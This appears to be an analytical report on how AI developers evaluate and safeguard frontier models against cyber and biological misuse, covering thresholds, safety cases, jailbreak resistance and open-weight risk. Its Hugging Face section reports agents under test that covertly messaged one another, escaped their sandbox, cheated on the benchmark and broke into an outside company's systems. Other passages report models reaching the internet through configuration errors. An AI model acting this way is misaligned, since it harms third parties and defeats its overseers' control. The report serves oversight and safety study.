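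OpenAI argues that these tasks are easier than designing something new, so a model that does badly on them probably has limited ability to do the harder work. The inference is reasonable, but the thresholds are provisional. OpenAI set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts and says that choosing a level was difficult.

The tests also cover only part of what Critical means. Predicting an experimental result with software doesn't show that an agent could run a laboratory. SecureBio's tests come somewhat closer to complete projects. In one, agents had to rebuild biological AI models from published papers without help. A helpful-only version of Astra reached 83 per cent of the published performance across six tasks, compared with 69 per cent for Sol. Astra was also the first model in SecureBio's testing to produce workable protein designs within the set limits on time and computing.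 These results are signs of progress in computational biology, much of which has ordinary scientific uses.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI added a Sequitur Research test of laboratory work. According to OpenAI's description, which Turner quotes, the model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, a job that would take several weeks in a real one. It planned the experiment, operated the instruments, handled samples, dealt with mistakes and interpreted the data, all without human guidance once a run had started. OpenAI regards the test as exploratory and has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

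The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility with ample support for the model, so it is more relevant to a government programme or a company than to a lone amateur, who would have no such laboratory to connect an agent to. A simulation can also leave out the small physical problems that stopped many of Hong and colleagues' participants. An agent that attacks computer networks needs only a computer and a connection, so autonomy removes more of the obstacles to a cyberattack than to a biological attack.

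OpenAI is also trying to measure originality with an exploratory test called EUREKA-Bench, in which agents invent and build new methods for problems in computational biology. The test scores a method's accuracy separately from its novelty, because an original method that works is more worrying than an original one that fails or a standard one that works.

### Will the agent comply with a harmful request?

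An agent that can carry out an attack may still refuse to. Testers can't judge this from its final message, because the agent might do half the work or take a harmful action before it reports a refusal. OpenAI therefore scores agents' actions as well as their replies. Its tests draw on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI reports that Astra was better than Sol at recognising harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or with planning a violent attack, and at avoiding harmful actions.

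OpenAI builds some of its cybersecurity test environments from records of real use because its earlier, fully artificial ones were less realistic. It scores each run from 0 for clearly forbidden behaviour to 1 for safe behaviour, then averages the scores across eight sources, five of which involve agents. A single harmful request is the easiest case to test. OpenAI warns that a user can spread a job across sessions, accounts and products so that every step looks permissible, and a test that scores one session at a time would miss this.

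Completion rates on security work show how much a model's compliance can differ from its ability. Under its ordinary settings, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for approved defenders, it completed 92 per cent. On tasks that imitate an attacker to test an organisation's defences, the rate rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. OpenAI designed these tasks to represent legitimate work, so the low rates under ordinary settings also measure how much help honest defenders lose. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 per cent of a separate, wider set of cyber requests.

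How often an agent refuses harmful requests can change quickly between versions. Before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio, an outside group, tested it on a task in which the model has to help somebody get past biosecurity screening. With the automatic filters off, an early version rarely refused, unlike the earlier GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. The updated model refused every request on the task, even with the filters off. Versions with all the release safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault alone would not have exposed the public, but one layer of protection had nearly disappeared between two releases.

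### Does success in a test carry over to real targets?

Many security specialists would object that a practice network differs from a real company's network. Real networks have staff who investigate odd behaviour, software that cuts off suspicious accounts, and years of undocumented changes that an intruder has to work out. The AI Security Institute's first practice networks had almost none of this. They were small and undefended, and the agent began with a foothold inside. The institute wrote that its results did not show how well these abilities would work against defended, real-world systems.

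The institute has since built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes the hardest, Zero Energy. This range imitates a company network whose design went through a security review. Its builders planted no deliberate way in, so an agent has to find a route they overlooked.

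In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with its twelfth stopped by an unrelated technical fault. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

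The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which would be unlikely if its true success rate on this network were below about 78 per cent. But every run took place on the same network, so the results don't show how the model would do on a different one. Thesis9 points out that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start and no security team was watching. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not expect the same help.

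The lack of a security team is probably the most important of these limits. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, Astra scored higher than Sol in finding and exploiting flaws (100 against 85 per cent) and in simulated network attacks (100 against 94), but about the same in evasion (52 against 51). An agent that breaks in very well but evades detection only moderately well may do much worse when somebody is looking for it. The institute plans to test this directly by adding active defences to its ranges.

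Evidence also comes from outside the tests, sometimes by accident. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems they were not supposed to touch. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, agents working on ExploitGym broke into another company's systems. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing passwords or keys that had been left exposed. This shows that real systems are sometimes easier to enter than test ones, because their owners make mistakes that no designer of a difficult test range would include.

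Criminals' use of agents was slower to show up. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. At the start of November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still saw no corresponding increase in exploitation. Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving software that lets agents carry out attacks. The two November reports may be compatible, because criminals could be using AI for attacks they would otherwise have made by hand, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total as much.

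The attackers did nothing like what Astra did to the browser. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The tools let them work faster, at larger scale and more persistently, at a lower cost. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

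The objection is therefore strongest for targets with good protections and alert staff, where nobody has published a convincing test. It is much weaker for the many organisations that have neither. An attacker who wants money can usually choose whom to attack, and needs only a few careless targets. Suppose an agent gets into only 1 in 100 organisations and each attempt costs $50. A thousand attempts would cost $50,000 and yield about ten successes, at a cost of $5,000 per success. A person working by hand could not try a thousand organisations in a reasonable time, so a success rate this low would once have made the scheme pointless, but it may no longer do so.

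These attackers often use cheap open models or buy illegal access to commercial ones, according to the NCSC. The AI Security Institute estimated that GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model it had tested by the summer, was four to seven months behind the best closed models, a smaller gap than it had measured before. If that gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra's September abilities between January and April 2027. The institute's result on Zero Energy, which it got with the safeguards off, would then be a better guide to what an ordinary criminal could use.

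## Why must testing become stricter as capability grows, and does it?

OpenAI's security experts supervised Astra for 41 hours while it worked on its browser attack. That effort would be wasted on a model that can't write a working program. If a model fails nearly every beginner's exercise in a cheap automated test, its developer can be fairly sure that it won't hack into a bank, even if the testers were careless. Until 2025, OpenAI could rely on what it called "our models' own limitations" to keep its releases safe.

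### Why the same test becomes less reassuring

Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability in 20 per cent of the models that have it, and never raises a false alarm. Before testing a weak model, a developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance it has the ability. If the test finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent.

For a model close to the threshold, the developer might start with a 50 per cent chance that the model has the ability. After the same clean result, that chance falls to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 1 in 6. To get back to 1 in 500, the developer would need a test that misses the ability only 0.2 per cent of the time, a hundredth as often as this one.

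Poor elicitation also does more damage near a threshold. Suppose a score of 50 would be worrying and a better scaffold would add 15 points. A model that scored 10 in the test would reach 25, still well below the threshold, so the testers' mistake would not affect the conclusion. A model that scored 40 would reach 55, and the developer would have released a dangerous model believing it was safe.

A miss also does more harm as capability grows. A developer who would accept a 1 in 500 chance of overlooking High ability might reasonably want a much lower chance of overlooking Critical ability, which covers kinds of attack that have no precedent.

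Once a model's ability has clearly passed a threshold, the developer has to show that misusers can't access that ability, because more tests of it can't make the model safer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

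Good evidence that a safeguard works requires many tests. If 300 randomly chosen attempts all fail to get past a safeguard, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such attempts would succeed. Showing that fewer than 0.1 per cent would succeed takes about 3,000 attempts, all of which must fail. If a new model made each successful misuse ten times as harmful, the developer would need the lower rate to keep the expected harm the same. Even 3,000 failed attempts may lead the developer to underestimate the risk, because real misusers don't choose their attempts at random but look for a weak spot and then use it repeatedly.

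Not every model needs the most thorough test. Thorough testing delays useful products, including tools for people who defend computer networks. But a developer can't know in advance which models are near a threshold, and two models in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests did much better than the trend predicted. The sensible approach is to give every model a quick test that is sensitive enough to identify which ones need thorough testing.

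### How the frameworks raise the standard

OpenAI's framework follows this pattern. It applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, to AI agents that substantially extend what is possible (even if only staff use them), and to small updates with unexpectedly large gains. All of these go through the automated tests. The Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who review the results, can ask for a slower "deep dive" before they decide. OpenAI promises outside testing only for models it thinks warrant it, and only "when available and feasible".

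If a model reaches High, OpenAI has to prepare a report on its safeguards before release. The report lists how the harm could occur, the safeguards against each route, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards have to be in place during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. A thief or a rogue employee could misuse an unreleased model, and the model itself might act without permission.

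One clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability in that area and weaker protections. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI added these conditions to avoid a race to the bottom. Still, if several developers had the same clause, each could reduce its protections to slightly above those of a weaker developer, and all of them could end up less protective than they began.

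OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate policy from May 2026 written to satisfy Californian and European law, explains why an automated test can't determine whether a model near a capability threshold has crossed it. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new level, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. The inquiry can end when a weak model fails, but if a strong model passes, the company needs other evidence, such as the judgement of specialists.

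Google DeepMind adds safety case reviews to its early alert thresholds. In its September 2025 framework, it promised a review before the public release of a model that had reached a relevant level, and extended the reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. The 2026 edition sets out a two-step assessment, first without mitigations and then with them. Of the three developers' approaches, this is the closest to the reasoning in Buhl and colleagues' paper.

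Anthropic used to have the most mechanical system of the three, with numbered safety levels and set protections for each. Under its current policy, the company instead has to argue in its Risk Reports that the overall risk is acceptable, and a more capable model should need a longer and better argument. This is more flexible when tests become outdated within months, but an outsider can judge only whether a Risk Report is convincing and can't easily say that Anthropic has broken a rule. OpenAI is easier to hold to its policy because the text specifies what must happen at each level, although this is less true of the Critical level.

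### Acting as if a threshold had been reached

When a model is near a capability threshold, the evidence often doesn't settle whether the model has crossed it. The developer can then wait for proof that the model is dangerous before adding safeguards, or add them now and keep them until someone proves that it isn't. Developers who announce that they "cannot rule out" a capability mean that they are doing the second.

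Anthropic made this choice in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model could give a novice serious help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it switched on the stricter protections. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold "even in the absence of direct evidence". In December 2025 it went further in cybersecurity, announcing in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. Two months later it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

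A precautionary rating is reasonable because rating a model too high does less harm than rating it too low. The first mistake denies some honest biologists and security workers help they should have had, while the second may give a misuser help with a weapon. But once the safeguards are on, the company has less reason to pay for a slow study of whether the model needed them, so the uncertainty can last for years. OpenAI still treats its models as High in biology without a large laboratory trial of a current model.

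Higher capability thresholds also place heavier restrictions on the developer. OpenAI has to add safeguards before it sells a model that reaches High, and its framework calls for a halt to development at Critical. A company therefore has the strongest commercial reason to conclude that a model is below the highest threshold, where a wrong conclusion would do the most harm.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it acknowledged that it might soon be impossible to clearly rule out that a model had reached the next capability threshold. Under the policy it had adopted in May 2025, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic might then need much stronger protections, and perhaps a pause if those weren't ready.

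That same month Anthropic replaced the policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* describes the change as a rollback of Anthropic's promise to pause training. In May Anthropic narrowed CB-2, its new-weapons threshold, and by August it was publishing Risk Reports based on the narrower version. It judged, though not with certainty, that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 met the threshold.

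Anthropic may well be right about both models, but the burden of proof has shifted, because the company no longer applies the next set of protections on doubt alone. OpenAI treated doubt as enough reason to apply stronger protections to Astra.

### The Hugging Face incident

Stricter tests of agents bring a danger that question sets did not, because testing whether an agent can break into computers means having it try. In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, the set of hacking challenges. To estimate their full ability, it had reduced their refusals and left off the filters that protect its public products. The agents were supposed to work in isolated environments without open internet access.

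OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents used weaknesses in shared internal software to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. An internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but Astra did not.

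The agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, though nobody had told them to attack it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents already had a correct answer by cheating, but had read about the test online and believed that the marking program required more. It didn't, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in.

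Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests four days later and disclosed its part on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

An internal team at OpenAI had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team, unaware of the significance of what colleagues had seen in May, repaired the affected service, and the cyber evaluations resumed.

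Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their independent investigation therefore left out the missed warnings in May and June, and the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of those.

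The incident was a failure of control rather than misuse, but it bears on misuse in two ways. It showed that the abilities measured in tests could work against a real company, though many agents pooled their efforts and some used an enormous amount of computing. It also exposed a conflict in how developers run misuse evaluations. To find out what a misuser could obtain, testers remove refusals, supply good tools and let the model keep trying, and each step makes an escape more likely and more damaging. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after the incident, using the public product's instructions and software could reduce the tendency to attack surrounding systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

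The conflict is only partial. Refusals and filters lower a test score, so testers have a reason to remove them. A monitor that watches the agents and alerts a human doesn't affect the score unless it has to interrupt them. OpenAI had such monitors in July but wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

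*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the explanation of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any tester faces this risk, because testers must decide how securely to contain a model before the evaluation shows how capable it is. If they base the containment on their best guess, it will be too weak whenever the model is more capable than they expected. They need to set it for the most capable model they might plausibly be dealing with, which applies the "cannot rule out" principle to the test itself.

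OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models do.

It also tried to measure whether the problem would recur. In a simulation based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, Sol targeted the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but good behaviour by a model doesn't adequately replace a secure environment. In September OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access.

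Other developers have had similar failures. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that a model under development at Meta hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured its environment. Frameworks become stricter partly through outside testing, but every new tester is another organisation that has to contain the model. When OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra, it also promised to recommend security controls to the outside groups that run its riskier tests.

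### What OpenAI did when Astra reached Critical

OpenAI announced its first doubts about Astra less than three weeks after it learned of the Hugging Face attack, so its responses to the two overlap.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
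| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after the research model reached the internet |
| 18 November | Described its safeguards for research, internal use and public release |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) treats the framework's instruction to "halt further development" at Critical as a commitment to pause. OpenAI paused a good deal of work, and Axios thought this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. But some Astra training and testing continued in environments that met the new controls. OpenAI also says the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident, so it isn't clear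 how much of the pause was due to Astra's rating.

OpenAI has a defence beyond the fact that its first finding was only a doubt. Read literally, the framework lets the halt end as soon as the company has specified adequate safeguards in writing, even if it has not finished building them or proved that they work.

The weakness is in the standard for safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet decided what they would have to achieve at a Critical level. Its closest answer came on 1 September, when it wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. It gave no required level of reliability for either. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per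 cent for Sol, but readers can't tell what figure would have been too low. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already objected that the sections on safeguards mostly set no level of assurance and so committed the company to little.

OpenAI also let its own timetable slip. Its 2025 framework says it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, which left about six months to make the update before the question arose of whether Astra had reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August, when models were already approaching or reaching the thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023.

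OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further than the old text in one respect, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model's rating. OpenAI was then still working on a framework to make such practices official. It appears not to have published a replacement for the old text by early December, although it had rated three models Critical by then.

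OpenAI's practice has changed more than its policy. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes separate protections for models in research, models used by staff and models released to the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next. Teams of OpenAI's models try to break out of the research environments, and a control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

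These arrangements are stricter than those OpenAI had in June, and they take up its time and computing power. They are also easier to reverse than a published commitment. On the day OpenAI described them, EconoTimes reported that California was suing the company over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, its agents had escaped from testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards, so the decision would no longer be OpenAI's.

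### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Stricter testing also needs people with the time and authority to do it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the agents' escape. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that OpenAI denied the report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

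The two sides disagree more about what to call the arrangement than about the arrangement itself. Senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says these leaders and the one responsible for AI self-improvement report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all of this work together.

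That might matter for a threat that crosses subjects, such as an agent that uses hacking to obtain biological data. But specialists who sit with the engineers may hear about a problem sooner, and the Hugging Face incident got as far as it did partly because one team's observations didn't reach another. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to bring the evidence together under either arrangement. OpenAI gave Astra the stricter rating after the reported change, so the new arrangement hasn't stopped the company from reaching an expensive conclusion.

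### Outside gradings and the developers' answers

Outside reviewers, including Stelling and colleagues, have mostly given the developers' policies low marks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on their safety practices more broadly. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI got a C and Google DeepMind a C−.

Some critics think particular policies have weakened as the models improved. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, which covered a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The 2025 version dropped the whole persuasion category. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's reasons unconvincing. He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thought OpenAI should still track it.

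These gradings rely heavily on what companies publish, so they may not reflect how well a company follows its own policy. In June 2026, OpenAI's framework required careful evaluations of cyber ability, but someone reading it could not have learned that OpenAI's monitors weren't running on those evaluations, or that staff had already seen agents reach the internet. The grades also predate the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026.

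Developers have two main answers to the charge that they aren't strict enough. One is that the science isn't ready. OpenAI accepts the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power as a goal, but doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody planned. An aircraft maker, by contrast, knows roughly how a slightly larger wing will behave. This answer is honest, but a developer that can't predict how its next model will behave also has a weaker case for building it on schedule.

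The other answer is competition, which was Anthropic's reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. OpenAI now makes a related argument for common rules. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) cites the company's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards.

The argument has some force, but OpenAI's experience in the autumn weakens it a little. The company paused its most capable models twice in about three months and held back another, yet in November it was still selling some of the strongest models in the world. It seems that a leading developer can pause briefly and stay competitive. It might not stay competitive after a year-long pause, which neither company has tried.

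By December OpenAI had proposed that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show at each one that their safeguards are adequate before they continue, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet proposed where to set the first threshold or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

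## How much of the capability can a misuser reach after release?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after concluding that the model had Critical ability in cybersecurity. The company released it because it judged that its safeguards would keep misusers from the most dangerous part of that ability. A misuse evaluation has to test this kind of judgement too. After estimating what a model can do without safeguards, testers need to find out how much of that a misuser could still get with the safeguards on.

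How much of a model's capability a misuser can reach depends on how they access it. Most people use a public service, but some have special permission, some work for the developer's suppliers, and some run a downloaded copy on their own computers. The same model can be well protected against one of these people and unprotected against another.

### Refusals, classifiers, monitoring and vetting

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and use classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to scan every conversation for sensitive topics in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it finds one, a slower model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. In higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can hold back the text during a further check.

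Account monitoring tracks what a person does over time. OpenAI can respond to a suspicious account by watching it more closely, making the model refuse more of its requests, or banning it. Anthropic also pays outside companies to watch forums and black markets for signs that people have found ways around its safeguards. In September it described five cases of possible biological misuse in which it had blocked accounts. McPhillips reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the users had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research.

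Under vetted access, a developer reserves its most sensitive capabilities for people or organisations it has checked.

Monitoring matters especially in biology. OpenAI is "less concerned about a single model response bypassing one defensive layer", because it thinks someone making a weapon would need tailored help many times. This is a good argument about beginners who get stuck at every step. Mowshowitz, discussing a similar argument from Anthropic, objects that some people may have only one or a few obstacles left, so a single conversation could help them a great deal.

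### Testing the layers separately and together

If testers examine only the finished product, a strong safeguard can hide the failure of a weak one. OpenAI therefore runs some of its tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other protections included in the released product.

One of these tests uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts, requests written to get past the model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was much larger for high-risk biology, where Astra refused 97.3 per cent and Sol 5.8 per cent. These results understate Sol's resistance to misuse, because OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. The test may also slightly overstate Astra's resistance, since only half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of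 Astra's training.

About 8.5 per cent of the cybersecurity prompts got past Astra's refusals. If a classifier caught nine in ten of the resulting answers, and its failures were unrelated to the model's, only 0.85 per cent of the prompts would produce an answer that reached the user. But if the prompts that get past the refusals also tend to get past the classifier, nearly all of the 8.5 per cent could succeed. OpenAI trains the model's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely. It also has testers attack the complete system, because testing each layer alone can't show how often both fail together.

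SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards on biology requests. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol. The other 17.1 per cent were not all dangerous failures, because the answers that got through in SecureBio's tests of Sol varied considerably in risk.

### What happens when a misuser keeps trying

A misuser who gets a refusal can try again. OpenAI therefore has another test, in which automated attackers talk with the model and adapt to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This worst-case measure is much harder to pass than an average over single attempts.

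Suppose a model resists 99 per cent of attempts to misuse it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is about 10 per cent for 10 attempts, 63 per cent for 100 and more than 99 per cent for 500.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The calculation overstates the danger if a person repeats a request that has already failed, because the model will probably refuse again, and understates it if the person learns from each refusal. Account monitoring can also limit the number of attempts. In this example, a ban after 10 attempts would reduce the chance of success to about 10 per cent, unless the misuser could open another account.

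The assumption of independence is least accurate when someone finds a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for many different requests. After the first success, most later requests succeed too. Testers therefore try to measure how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak.

The AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The testers still broke every system they tried. Getting help with biological misuse took them about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to break, as differences in capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the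 variation in resistance. Davies attributes the improvement to the engineering work that developers put into safeguards.

OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind, and tries to make them slow and expensive to find. One part of its automated search on Astra took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single AI chip. Its searches found new ways to get help developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no way past the safeguards that left the model able to do the dangerous work. They could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt, which an ordinary user can't, so their failure is fairly strong evidence.

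Some other developers' models are far easier to break. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models in July for the research organisation FAR.AI. They tried combinations of known attack methods, some random and some chosen by experts, on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They called a combination universal if it succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time in at least one of five subject areas.

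| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Sol's result is striking because, without its classifiers, the model had refused few of OpenAI's adversarial biology prompts. The two tests used different attacks, but the classifiers probably account for much of the difference. Resistance to jailbreaks can also improve in only one subject. Expert combinations produced 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas.

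A universal jailbreak may exist even if the test score is zero. If 1,000 randomly chosen attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. Timm and colleagues' methods allow more than 100 million combinations, so at that rate hundreds of thousands might work. Their test also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and they warn that passing it does not guarantee a model is secure.

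### Public, restricted and downloadable models

On a public service, a developer can use all of these safeguards and change them after release. The service is open to almost anybody, so the safeguards have to work against strangers with unknown motives.

Vetted users face fewer restrictions. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders more of Astra's cyber ability, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security. Anthropic went further with its Mythos model. Zhang reports that Anthropic did not release it publicly because of cybersecurity concerns, and instead offered restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic and Google also keep the most cyber-capable versions of several newer models behind separate levels of access.

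Evaluators need to test the vetting as well as the model. A criminal might steal an approved person's account, or an approved person might use the model for something outside the agreed work. OpenAI includes both possibilities in its threat model. A vetted programme has fewer users than a public service, but each stolen account is worth more to a misuser.

Developers have the least control over open-weight models, because the classifiers, monitoring and bans they use on a public service don't apply to a downloaded copy. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Evaluators of an open-weight model therefore shouldn't assume that refusals will protect the public.

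### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, criticised recent releases in which developers reported only how often the published version refused unsafe requests, since an attacker could alter that version. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million to spend on computing, who could change an existing model substantially but couldn't build one as good from scratch. They then made their own versions, which OpenAI did not release, by removing the model's refusals and increasing its ability in biology or cybersecurity as much as they could.

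The researchers reduced refusals of unsafe requests to almost zero without making the model less capable. On one set of long written biology questions, the ordinary version scored zero because it refused, while the strengthened version beat the human experts. The strengthened version did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Overall, the strengthened versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

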